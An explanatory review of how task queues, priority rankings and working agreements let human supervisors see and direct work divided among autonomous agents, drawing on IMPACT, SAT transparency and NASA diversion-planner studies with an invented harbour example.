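# Showing human supervisors how work is divided with autonomous agents: task queues, shared priorities and working agreements

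## What does a supervisor need to see when agents take on work?

An autonomous agent is software or a robot that carries out tasks without step-by-step commands. Its supervisor is the person who is responsible for the work and can assign, approve, change or stop it. When agents can pick up tasks on their own, the supervisor needs to see who has taken each task, in what order and with whose permission. Engineers have built displays that show this in naval, air force and aviation control stations, and more recently for people supervising AI agents that work on computers.

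In an invented example, a harbour supervisor oversees two uncrewed boats, North and South, and five open tasks: inspect a dark buoy, survey a silted channel, photograph a damaged hull, collect a water sample, and check a report of a person in the water. Either boat can take a task from the list by itself. The supervisor's map marks both boats as "active" but doesn't show which task each is doing. Although nothing has broken down, the supervisor can't tell whether North, South or both are responding to the report of a person in the water. Possibly neither is, because each boat's software has counted the task as the other's. The supervisor can spend a minute checking the boats' records, or assign the task again and risk turning round a boat that was almost there.

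### Who decides who does what

The harbour uses *supervisory control*, in which automation steers the boats from moment to moment while a person sets the goals, monitors progress, and intervenes when something goes wrong. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines the term similarly. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. The harbour supervisor sees only two moving icons on the screen, so they can monitor the boats but cannot diagnose problems or intervene.

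*Task allocation* means deciding whether a person or an agent does a task. Designers can decide this once, before the system goes into use, for example by assigning surveys to the boats and emergency calls to people. In *adaptive* allocation, the system itself changes the division while work goes on. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists possible triggers for such a change: critical events in the mission, a model of the operator, or live measurements of the operator's performance and physiology. For instance, the harbour software might hand emergency calls to a boat whenever the supervisor takes more than thirty seconds to answer. In *adaptable* allocation, the person makes the change, for example by dragging a task from one boat to the other or taking it back.

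A fixed division of work is easy to learn but can become unsuitable as conditions change. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, point out that a person or machine may suit a task at one moment and not at another. Adaptive allocation, in which the system reassigns tasks, can handle these changes, and the evidence for it is reasonably good. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that it reliably lowers workload and moderately improves performance. The analysis also found risks when the system switches tasks opaquely or at a bad moment, which fits an older complaint that adaptive systems are hard to predict. Adaptable allocation avoids the surprise by leaving the switching to the supervisor, but this gives them another job, probably when they have the least time for it.

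These options have different display requirements. A supervisor can learn a fixed division of work from a manual and may remember a change they made themselves. When the system makes the change, the supervisor has to find out from the screen. The same is true when agents choose their own tasks, even if nobody designed them as "adaptive automation".

How much a supervisor can do about an allocation also depends on when the agent acts. With a person *in the loop*, the agent waits for approval. THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles, works roughly this way. Parasuraman and colleagues describe it as automating much of the information gathering, analysis and choice, while a person controls the execution. With a person *on the loop*, the agent acts while the supervisor watches and can intervene. The National Academies define "on the loop" more strictly, for operations so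 fast or so numerous that nobody expects people to step in before an error occurs. The person can then only switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. An organisation may believe its supervisor can intervene in time and find, once the agents speed up, that the supervisor can only respond after an error.

### What it costs when the work is hidden

NASA's researchers have a short list of what goes wrong with automation. Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, name four problems:

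- Automation is *brittle*: it works well across a range of situations and needs a person at the edges of that range.
- It is *opaque*: the interface does little to help people understand or follow what the system is doing.
- People's trust is *miscalibrated*, so that they lean on the automation when they should not or ignore it when it is right.
- People drop *out of the loop*. Once the automation does the work they lose track of the situation, and recovering from a failure often goes worse than if they had done the job by hand.

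Opacity makes the other three worse. Brittleness, for example, would be tolerable if the supervisor could see when an agent was nearing its limits. Suppose South's software copes with traffic but not with fog, and fog is coming in. A supervisor who knows that South has the urgent task can move it to North in time, instead of learning of the problem when South stops.

Miscalibrated trust can make the errors of a more reliable aid more harmful than those of a less reliable one. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which participants in a simulated battle had to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and match a friendly unit against it. Some got a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances, and decided for themselves. Others got advice in one of three strengths: all the pairings in order of priority, the top three, or the single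 best. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. Correct advice improved decisions, and stronger advice improved them more. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically at all three strengths, but not among people who had only the facts. The fall was greater with the 80 per cent aid than with the 60 per cent one, presumably because people who seldom see errors stop looking for them.

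The mildest form of advice in the experiment was a full list of tasks in priority order, and it still misled people when the order was wrong. Sorting the harbour's five tasks by urgency on a display is therefore a form of advice, even if the designers don't think of it that way.

Telling supervisors to pay closer attention is a weak remedy for these problems. Amy Pritchett, a professor quoted in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, calls human operators "poor monitors" and traces this point to a 1951 National Research Council report. She adds that a person can delegate authority to an agent, and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Because supervisors remain responsible for work that people monitor poorly, designers should at least put the facts needed for monitoring where supervisors will see them.

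### What the display should contain

Three devices supply most of those facts. A *task queue* is a displayed list of tasks with the owner, order and status of each, such as the Task Manager in IMPACT, a US military research station for directing uncrewed vehicles. It shows the harbour supervisor who has a task and how far along it is. A *priority ranking* sets the order of tasks or options and includes the rule that produces that order. It shows why the person in the water comes before the buoy, or why they don't. A *working agreement* is a set of rules, made in advance, on which tasks an agent may do, under what conditions, and when it must ask. It shows whether South was allowed to drop the survey and go. The abstract of *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* similarly redefines a "level of automation" as a pattern of roles and authorizations attached to tasks. On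 that view, an agent's autonomy can vary by task, so it may be free to survey a channel but need permission to approach a swimmer.

The most widely used guide to how much detail each device should show is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) asked what an agent's interface would have to show to support each of these three parts. They use *transparency* to mean how well an interface lets a person understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

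Level 1 of the model covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. In the harbour example, the supervisor might see that South is heading for the person in the water. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it considered. The supervisor would now also see that South is nearer and North is low on fuel. Level 3 adds what the agent projects will happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain the projection is. In this case, South is projected to arrive in six minutes, but the reported position is accurate only to within 300 metres.

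The reasoning at level 2 is worth showing when the supervisor knows something the agent does not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later account of the model, describes an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which no longer matters. A person who can see the constraints can tell the agent to drop that one, but might never notice from the plan alone that it could be better. In the harbour, the supervisor may know that a crew refuelled North an hour ago.

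Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects, not all of which are needed in every situation, whereas in the psychology of situation awareness each level builds on the one below. Under time pressure a supervisor may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, and can leave the reasoning for later. Extra levels also give the supervisor more to read, and experiments are needed to show whether they help enough to justify that effort. In one early test, people predicted a simulated robot's next state better with all three levels than with fewer.

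SAT describes what an agent shows about itself, so it doesn't cover tasks that no agent has taken. In the harbour case, even if each boat had its own panel with all three levels filled in perfectly, the supervisor could still miss that nobody has the fifth task, because neither panel would list it. A shared queue would show that task as a row with no owner.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues start from the team, and their three criteria make this kind of omission easier to notice. *Observability* means that each party shows the others the relevant parts of its status and what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. *Predictability* means that others can rely on a party's actions when they plan their own. A working agreement can help by settling those actions beforehand. *Directability* means that parties can influence one another's behaviour, whether by assigning a task, making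 a suggestion or giving a warning.

Designers can easily build the first two and forget the third. A supervisor who can see the queue but cannot move anything in it knows what is happening but cannot change it. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, derive directability from accountability, reasoning that people must be able to stop a process, change its course or override it because they ultimately answer for how the system performs.

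Johnson and colleagues call for sufficient observability, predictability and directability, rather than the maximum, to support the ways in which the parties depend on each other. They warn that too much information can be as bad as too little. The harbour supervisor needs to see at a glance who owns the urgent task, but needs South's engine temperature only when the engine is going to make South late.

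### How to tell whether a display supports oversight

Almost any display could be said to support oversight, so the claim needs a falsifiable form. Chen and colleagues provide most of one by combining the quality of the automation's suggestion with the operator's response to it, which gives five outcomes.

| The agent's proposal | What the supervisor does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
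| Right | Overrides it | Disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it with a correct change | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it with another mistake | Error |

*Calibrated reliance* means a high rate of use when the agent is right and a high rate of disuse when it is wrong. Designers have to look at both rates, because two supervisors with the same overall score can differ on each. Suppose two supervisors each review 100 proposed allocations, 90 of them right and 10 wrong. The first accepts everything and so catches no errors, leaving 90 tasks with the right owner. The second corrects 8 of the 10 wrong allocations but spoils 8 of the right ones, which also leaves 90 tasks with the right owner. The second supervisor is much better if one of the 10 wrong allocations concerns a person in the water.

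Chen and colleagues state that people's trust in an agent should fall if the display reveals that the agent is unreliable, so a designer should not expect good transparency to increase trust.

Their table doesn't record when the supervisor catches an error, and oversight depends on that timing. According to the National Academies' glossary, people who are out of the loop are slower to notice a problem and then slower to understand it, and both delays come before any correction. Catching an error after South has spent ten minutes going the wrong way may count as "proper disuse" in the table even if it is too late to help the swimmer. A fair test therefore records whether the supervisor detected the error and whether they intervened in time to change the outcome.

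Whether people like the display is a separate question, and by far the easiest one to measure. Lachter and colleagues had participants follow 30 simulated aircraft, with and without a set of new tools. The tools showed the reasons for a recommended diversion, let the operator change the weight of each factor, and offered *plays*, named plans that a supervisor calls up with one command and the automation fills in. Participants rated their preference for the tools at 8.5 out of 9 and their agreement that the tools reduced their workload at 8.33. Workload probes during the runs showed a smaller effect, with a mean of 1.7 with the tools and 2.3 without (p = .07, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Participants liked having plays but did not always understand what a play was for. The results do not include how many bad recommendations participants caught, so they cannot show whether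 the tools made anyone a better supervisor.

People may also misjudge what they need to see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that more transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but that letting them choose the level did no better than a fixed setting. Sheridan long ago urged his profession to watch what people do rather than "what they say they do, or say they like". For the harbour, that means simulating the night shift many times. The allocation is sound in some runs, but in others the urgent task goes to the wrong boat, or to neither, without warning. The experimenter records how soon the supervisor spots the bad allocations, whether the right boat still arrives in time, and how often the supervisor interferes with sound allocations.

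## What does a shared task queue show, and how is it built?

The Task Manager in IMPACT is a useful example of a shared task queue because its designers described several versions of it and what users disliked. IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) lets one supervisor defend a simulated military base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. The supervisor rarely steers them. To have an aircraft watch a building, the supervisor calls a play and software fills in the rest. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how the software divides that work. An agent recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel use, an algorithm finds a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a monitoring program alerts the supervisor if the vehicle is going to be late.

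Plays cover what the vehicles do. The Task Manager lists the jobs behind the plays, which the supervisor also has to track. One example is a standing request to check the ammunition dump every half-hour, which is easy to forget when a car has just run the gate. The owners it shows are the people and software agents who direct the vehicles, not the vehicles themselves. In the harbour, a queue built this way would show whether the supervisor or a software assistant was handling the report of a person in the water. To find out which boat had gone, the supervisor would look at the play called for that task.

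### How a message becomes a task

Much of the work in IMPACT arrives as chat messages. *Machine Learning Approach for Task Generation in Uncertain Environments* (Marsh, Dzieciuch and Lange, 2017) breaks a message into four elements: a time, a place, a duration and the vehicle or sensor needed. One example calls for a security vehicle at Gate 2 for ten minutes. Other requests are harder for software to interpret, such as one that starts on "message arrival", applies to the "current location" and lasts for "infinity". Tasks can also start from events such as mortar fire, for which IMPACT has ready-made plays.

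The software then has to match the message or event to a known type of task. A match saves the supervisor some work, because the Task Manager can link the task to the parts of the station required for it. In the 2016 version, starting a task sometimes set up those parts in advance.

It seems to have taken the designers a few years to automate the matching. In the 2016 design, software drew tasks from chat, but a year later Marsh and colleagues wrote that users still had to create their own tasks, and they left extracting structured information from chat for further development. By 2019 an agent was doing more of this. *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management* (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that responds to events reported in chat by displaying an icon for each corresponding task. The supervisor can act on the task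 through the icon.

### What a task is made of

In the early designs, each entry in the queue had an underlying *task model* that showed how a job breaks down into smaller jobs. The model was a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop.

The graph has two kinds of node. A *task* is something that has to be done, and a *method* is one way of doing it. Arrows run from each task to its possible methods, and from each method to its subtasks. A subtask is itself a task and can have methods of its own. The arrows never form a loop, so a task can't be part of itself. A task is finished when every subtask of one chosen method is finished, and the other methods can then be ignored.

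Marsh and colleagues describe a sequence of decisions a supervisor might make after a single damaging event at the base. The supervisor sends two vehicles with cameras to investigate the damage, sends emergency vehicles to Point Alpha, orders an inspection of closed roads for obstacles, and carries on until the next message. In the task model, the first three could be subtasks of one method for responding to damage. Investigating the damage might itself have two methods, a flight over the site or a visit by a ground patrol. If the weather grounded the aircraft, the software could switch to the ground patrol without changing the entry in the supervisor's queue.

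The model also marks which methods suit a person, which suit software, and which need both. For example, software can plan the flight over the site, while a person judges whether the smoke in the picture matters. So when a new task appears, the system has to choose who will do it and by what method, and each choice limits the other. An agent can be responsible for the whole investigation only if there is a method it can complete alone.

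The designers wanted the software to base the choice on factors including the supervisor's workload, their record on that type of task and the rules in the working agreement. Marsh and colleagues describe a simple version, in which the computer can take over a task it is able to do if the supervisor is overloaded.

### Queues, hand-overs and the log

The 2016 Task Manager had two queues, one for the person and one for the agent. A marker on each task showed whether it was starting, ongoing or stopped. The supervisor could give tasks to the agent, take tasks back, and add new ones. The default order was first in, first out, because the designers were still working on how to rank tasks.

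The supervisor could see what the agent had taken on, but not its reasoning. The designers also proposed that selecting one of the agent's ongoing tasks could bring up everything a person would need to do it. This would let the supervisor work "on the loop", following the task closely enough to take it over.

Showing both queues can also help the supervisor catch a mistaken hand-over. The designers expected that if the software wrongly classified the supervisor as overloaded and started moving tasks to the agent, the supervisor would notice from the agent's queue. That is plausible in their example because the supervisor has time to look, but an overloaded supervisor may not notice when the software hands over the wrong task.

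Finished tasks leave the queue. The designers suggested adding a history of recently completed tasks, mainly to give people a sense of accomplishment. They also planned to record, for research, how users dropped tasks, switched between them and dealt with interruptions. Both would be forms of *activity log*, a record of events made by the surrounding system rather than by the agent.

A log also lets a supervisor who has been busy find out what the agent did in the meantime. For this, it needs an entry for each change of owner, with the time and who made the change. If the software assistant in the harbour took over the swimmer report at 02:10 and handed it back at 02:25, a log with only the entry "completed by supervisor" would leave out the fifteen minutes when the assistant had the report.

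### What the queue misses and misreads

A queue can only show tasks that a person or system has put into it. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that the Task Manager can help only if it has a representation that connects events in the operation to tasks. If a harbour supervisor decides to watch a drifting fishing boat but doesn't enter the task, no one else can see that task, and nobody watches the boat after the supervisor goes off shift.

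Marsh and colleagues note that entering tasks by hand can become onerous when the user is overloaded, so the queue is likely to be least complete when the supervisor is busiest. The designers proposed counting the deadlines missed in a given period as one simple gauge of overload. Unrecorded tasks have no deadlines in the system, so a supervisor with many of them could appear to have time for more work.

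Marsh and colleagues tried to reduce the manual work by having software learn from users when to create tasks. The software records the state of the simulation whenever a user creates a task, and creates the same task again when the current state is close enough to a recorded one. This technique, *k-nearest neighbours*, classifies a new case by the recorded cases most similar to it.

"Close enough" is hard to define, partly because a vehicle's state includes its position, speed, heading and remaining energy, all in different units. Marsh and colleagues standardised these variables, which usually means subtracting a variable's average from each value and dividing by its standard deviation. A difference in altitude then doesn't outweigh a difference in fuel just because the numbers are larger. The team still had to decide whether each variable should count equally, whether one vehicle's state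 could stand in for another's, and how similar two states must be before the software creates a task. A loose threshold fills the queue with tasks nobody needs, but vehicle states hardly ever match exactly, so the software rarely creates any tasks if the threshold is strict.

A more basic difficulty is that the software isn't given the user's reason for creating the task. The reason could be anything in the simulation or, presumably, something the user knew that was not in the data. Marsh and colleagues present the method as an initial effort and give no figures for how often it created the right task.

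Misread messages can add false or duplicate tasks to the queue. In the harbour, "nobody in the water at the buoy, disregard" contains most of the words of a real alarm, so a crude word matcher could create an urgent task from it. Two messages about the same swimmer could also become two tasks, with the supervisor working on one and the software assistant on the other. Marsh and colleagues suggest grouping messages and sensor readings that are close together in time or place. That would remove many duplicates, but it could also merge reports of two swimmers into one task.

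The designers of the 2016 version expected some mistakes of this kind, and reasoned that a person who could see both the queues and the chat window should be able to reconcile them. This works better for false tasks than for missing ones, because the supervisor can see a false task on the screen and question it. The later version made tasks easier to check by keeping the original chat message with each task's details. When a message produces no task, the supervisor can find the omission only by reading the chat. A separate list of messages that the software could not match would help, although it would not catch messages matched to the wrong task.

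### How users' complaints changed the display

By 2019 the Task Manager had replaced the two queues with a single display of icons, arranged in rows with the most important tasks at the top. The line style of the circle around each icon showed who owned the task: solid for the user's own tasks, dotted for a teammate's, and dashes and dots for tasks that needed both. Selecting an icon opened a window with the original message, the time since the task was created, and the subtasks with their completion status. Users could assign or trade subtasks in this window.

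Twenty-four people rated this version after using it in an experiment on team structures, half of them with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On a scale where 5 was the most positive, their ratings averaged 4.46 for whether it prioritised tasks appropriately, 4.42 for whether the steps to take were clear, 4.38 for its overall look and feel, and 4.04 for whether the icons were intuitive. Nobody seems to have disliked the look and feel, because if all 24 answered, the average and standard deviation (0.49) fit only fifteen scores of 4 and nine of 5.

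The high score for prioritisation shows only that the order seemed right to users. People can also accept a wrong order, as they did with the ranked lists in the battle simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues describe.

The same users had three complaints about how long it took to find things:

- They had to open a task to see important details, especially how much of it was complete.
- They could not easily tell which plays belonged to which task.
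- They could not see at a glance how much work they had or how the team had divided it, because they had to check the circle around every icon.

Frost and colleagues addressed each complaint in a redesign that kept all the earlier functions. A bar under each icon now has one section per subtask. Each section fills in when its subtask is complete, and clicking it shows the details. Each task has its own colour, and its plays appear in that colour across the station's displays. Columns replace the circles, so a task's horizontal position shows who owns it.

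| | 2016 version | 2019 version | 2022 redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One queue for the person, one for the agent | Line style of the circle around the icon | Columns for "mine", "shared" and each teammate |
| Order | First in, first out by default | Rows by priority | Rows by priority |
| Progress | Starting, ongoing or stopped | List of subtasks in a separate window | Bar under the icon with a section per subtask |

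The columns are probably the biggest improvement for someone trying to see who has which task. A dotted circle meant only "a teammate", which is enough for a team of two but not for a supervisor with four agents. Each teammate can have their own column, and a long column makes an overloaded teammate easy to spot.

By default, though, the redesign shows only the "mine" and "shared" columns, and the user has to click an icon to see what teammates are doing. Frost and colleagues received mixed feedback on whether to show teammates' tasks at all, though everyone agreed that being able to look them up was valuable. The compromise makes sense for colleagues who each have their own work. But a supervisor is also responsible for the agents' tasks, and this design hides them until the supervisor thinks to look.

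Frost and colleagues describe line styles and columns for the user's tasks, teammates' tasks and shared tasks, but neither version has an obvious place for a task that nobody has taken. This may not matter much in IMPACT if every task gets an owner as soon as it appears. In the harbour, where a task can go unclaimed, an "unassigned" column would be the most important one on the screen.

A blank section of the progress bar can mean that nobody has started the subtask, that an agent is halfway through it, or that the agent is stuck. Giving a play the same colour as its task makes the two easier to connect, but two plays that serve the same task now look alike, whereas IMPACT had previously used colour to tell plays apart.

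### Whether the queue helps

The designers expected the queue to help first with memory. Supervisors have to remember to do things later, often after an interruption, and people are prone to forget such intentions. With a list on the screen, they no longer have to hold everything in their heads. The designers expected this benefit even if the person did all the work without an agent. They also hoped a visible list would motivate people to finish tasks, although it could just as well lead them to finish the easy ones first.

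The designers also expected a queue to help coordination by showing who is responsible for what, especially in teams put together at short notice. The person and the agent could refer to the same tasks, and each could see what the other had started or finished. The designers based these expectations on research into human teams and presented them as claims for future experiments to test.

The experiments on IMPACT tested other features. An early 20-minute trial tested calling plays by mouse, touch or speech. Six participants completed it, each directing six vehicles. They generally liked the idea of touch and speech, but when free to choose they mostly used the mouse. Two used speech and one used touch, and nobody correctly completed a play by touch. The speech system got about 22 per cent of words wrong even in commands it was built to recognise. Similar faults in a task queue could discourage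 supervisors from entering or reassigning tasks, and the list would soon be out of date.

A larger evaluation compared the IMPACT interface with a baseline. Eight participants each directed twelve vehicles in four one-hour trials, using both interfaces at two levels of mission complexity. They performed better with IMPACT and preferred it. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, 2017) also conclude from evaluation results that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles.

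Since each participant used both interfaces, differences in skill between people are unlikely to explain the result. But the study compared whole interfaces, so it cannot show how much any one part contributed. Participants might have done better because they could call plays faster, even if the task queue didn't help. The ratings of the 2019 Task Manager are about the queue itself, but no group worked without one, so they cannot show whether it improved performance. To measure the queue's effect, experimenters would have to remove only the queue and keep the vehicles, plays and agents the same.

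In 2022 Frost and colleagues proposed comparing people's performance with the old and new versions of the Task Manager, and predicted that people would be more effective with the new one and prefer it. They do not appear to have published the results, though a report may exist under another title. The comparison would not show whether having a task queue helps at all, because participants would have one in both conditions.

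## How can people and agents work from the same priorities?

The order of a task queue usually determines which task the next free agent takes. In the Task Manager that Frost and colleagues redesigned, the top row holds the most important tasks, but the row doesn't show why a task is ranked there. A supervisor and several agents can work from the same priorities only if they all order tasks by the same rule. The supervisor also needs to be able to see that rule and change it when it gives the wrong order.

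### Four ways to order tasks

*First come, first served* means handling tasks in the order they arrive. That order is easy to predict, and nobody has to judge which task matters more. But if the report of a person in the water arrived last of the harbour's five tasks, the boats would deal with it last.

*Fixed priority* ranks types of task in advance, for example rescues before inspections and inspections before surveys, so the report of the swimmer goes to the top. If higher-ranking tasks keep arriving, the boats may never survey the channel, a problem called *starvation*.

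*Rising priority* prevents starvation, in which a task waits indefinitely, by moving tasks up the list as time passes. One version always takes the task with the nearest deadline. If a single boat can switch between tasks without losing time, and some order would meet every deadline, this rule will meet them all. If the boat can't meet every deadline, the rule doesn't help choose which to miss. It would put a routine buoy inspection due at 14:00 ahead of rescuing a swimmer who can hold out until 14:10.

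Another version counts up from a task's arrival. *Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) describes a rule under which waiting patients gain points, and a doctor who becomes free sees the patient with the most. Each patient's total is

points = β × (time now − time of arrival)

where β is a rate that depends on the patient's class, such as their triage grade. A patient with a mild complaint can eventually overtake one with a more serious complaint who arrived later.

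Suppose the harbour gives rescues 10 points for each minute they wait and inspections 1. A buoy inspection that has waited an hour has 60 points, while a new call to rescue a swimmer starts at zero and takes 6 minutes 40 seconds to overtake it. Any boat that became free before then would go to the buoy. To prevent this, the designers would have to start rescues with more points or keep them in a fixed class above all other tasks.

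The two rules also behave differently when there is nearly too much work to handle. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) shows that when priority accumulates, waiting times grow without limit in every class as the load approaches capacity, so the top classes lose the protection that fixed priority gives them. The accumulation rates still determine how long each class waits relative to the others. At the harbour's rates, inspections would wait on average ten times as long as rescues, but waits for rescues would also keep growing.

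The fourth way is a *weighted score*, which combines several criteria into one number:

score = (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + …

Each value measures how well a task does on one criterion, usually from 0 to 1. Each weight sets how much that criterion counts, and the weights usually add up to 1. Tasks then go in order of score.

### How the weights decide the order

Suppose the harbour scores tasks on urgency and importance. A boat has to collect the water sample (Task A) before the tide turns, but the sample matters little, so the task scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.3 on importance. Photographing the damaged hull (Task B) can wait longer but matters more, so it scores 0.5 on urgency and 0.8 on importance.

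| Weight on urgency | Weight on importance | Score of A | Score of B | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.59 | A |
| about 0.56 | about 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.68 | B |

If w is the weight on urgency and 1 − w is the weight on importance, A scores 0.3 + 0.6w and B scores 0.8 − 0.3w. They tie when 0.9w = 0.5, or w ≈ 0.56.

The order of the two tasks differs between the top and bottom rows of the table only because somebody decided that importance should count for more. The facts about the sample and the hull are the same in both rows. A display that lists "1. Water sample, 2. Hull" without the weights hides the decision that determined the order. The supervisor may agree with every fact about both tasks and still disagree with the order, without being able to tell why.

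Showing the weights helps, but few people can work out in their heads how a weight of 0.7 affects the order of a list. The display could also show the tipping point, for example "the sample stays first unless the weight on urgency falls below 0.56". The values being weighted need checking too. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the hull would go first if the sample's urgency were 0.7 instead of 0.9, an error someone could easily make by misreading the tide table.

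### A diversion planner with visible weights

NASA researchers tried visible weights in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a tool that recommends where an airliner should land when it can't continue to its destination. It scores nearby airports on factors such as risk, fuel, distance, arrival time and medical facilities, and ranks them by overall score. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes a trial of an early version with five dispatchers and five pilots. The participants found it useful, but one commented, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing", and so relied more on personal judgement. Operators could already adjust the weights in that version, but this doesn't seem to have been enough to make the priorities clear.

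In the next study, *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues put the weights on sliders above the list of airports. Each of 13 plays had its own preset weights. The play for a medical emergency gave extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time. In one example, the planner ranked Cheyenne first because it had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver's airport was closer to the aircraft but further from its trauma centre. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could move the sliders and run the ranking again.

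Four dispatchers and two airline pilots took part in what appears to be the same 30-aircraft trial that Lachter and colleagues described. Each participant did one 50-minute session with the new features and one without. Each session included about six diversions. The planner ranked airports in both sessions, but only the new version showed the factors and weights behind the ranking.

Participants were more confident that the diversions they chose were appropriate when they had the new features (7.83 out of 9) than when they didn't (6.33, p = .01). The other four comparisons between the two sessions were not significant, including whether the planner's recommendations were acceptable (6.67 with the features, 5.33 without) and whether participants would rely on them without hesitation (5.67 with, 5.17 without). With only six participants, the study could easily have missed real differences.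 The one significant result is also weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because making five comparisons raises the chance of a false positive.

Participants rated the weights 8.33 out of 9 for usefulness in diversion decisions, and one said they "gave me the ability to see why". But the new version also had an electronic checklist and a table that gave the factors in familiar units such as nautical miles, and either could have raised confidence even without the weights. Accounts of the study also differ on whether the planner's written reasons appeared on the map in both versions or only in the new one.

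In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues report that the same six people took an average of 101.2 seconds per change of flight plan with the new features, against 63.7 without (p = .026). They looked at the planner for about twice as long (53.6 seconds against 27.5) and probably spent less time on other displays, such as the flight instruments and airport charts (9.6 seconds against 15.5, p = .06). Adjusting the sliders accounts for only part of the extra time, because people seem to have looked at the planner longer even when they left the sliders alone (41.9 seconds, p = .08).

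The extra 37 seconds could help if people used them to check the ranking, but the delay could be dangerous with a fire on board. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the diversions were better, but we can't tell from their results. Higher confidence would be harmful if the chosen airports were no better.

Five of the six participants changed the weight on distance when a fire broke out in an aircraft's lavatory. No more than two people changed any weight in any other event. Presumably the five wanted the nearest suitable runway, and the preset weights didn't give distance enough weight. If nearly all the experts correct a default in the same way, the default is probably wrong, so a log of slider movements could help designers improve the presets.

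### Changing a planner's goals during a mission

A planner that directs several vehicles can use the same arithmetic to score a whole plan. It tries to maximise a formula called the *objective function*, whose weights designers usually fix before the system goes into use. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the weights during a mission.

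Thirty people each directed four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, in two 20-minute missions to find, track and sometimes destroy moving targets. The planner could prioritize covering new ground, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking known targets, destroying hostile ones, and saving fuel. One group had a fixed objective function, another could select one priority at a time, and a third could select any combination. Selecting a priority gave it a weight of 1. Unselected priorities dropped to 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which dropped to 0.

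The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, which covered the area searched, targets found and tracked, and hostile targets destroyed. People who could combine priorities did better than the fixed group at updating the status of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived, a sign of better situation awareness. They also rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other groups did, but were no more satisfied with the planner's plans. As before, more control made people more confident but did not clearly improve overall performance.

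Selecting one priority at a time had a more mixed effect. In one mission, the orders for the first five minutes prioritized searching for new targets, and the group working this way found the most targets in that period. But its members had to keep switching between goals, and changed the objective function an average of 28.3 times, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine priorities. Three people in the one-priority group destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Three cases are too few to show that the interface was responsible, because if it made no difference and the groups were of equal size, all three would still fall in the same group about one time in eleven.

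Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions in advance. The instructions told them to seek high target value and short mission time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. But participants also considered other factors, including how much risk they would accept, and they rated the interface that gave them the most control highest. The plans they made with more control may have been worse, or the two measures may have left out something that should count. Researchers can't tell which unless they and the participants agree beforehand on what makes a good plan.

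### Where human guidance helped a planner

Agents also need to share priorities with one another. The vehicles in Clare and colleagues' experiment divided tasks by auction. Each vehicle based its bid on how much a task would add to the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. This works only if all the vehicles score plans the same way. If North's software gave the most weight to urgency and South's to fuel, the higher bid wouldn't show which boat was the better choice.

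The supervisor decided which tasks went into the plan. In an earlier experiment with the same system, reported in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues measured what these decisions contributed. Participants could add searches, test "what if" changes to the plan, and accept or alter the planner's proposals. The software prompted them to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, since frequent replanning can overload people. For comparison, one "perfectly obedient" operator accepted every proposal and never added a search without being asked.

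| Part of the mission | Effect of human guidance |
|---|---|
| Finding targets | Better at all three intervals, by up to 50 per cent |
| Searching the area | Up to 30 per cent more area at 30 and 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Neutralising hostile targets | No significant difference |

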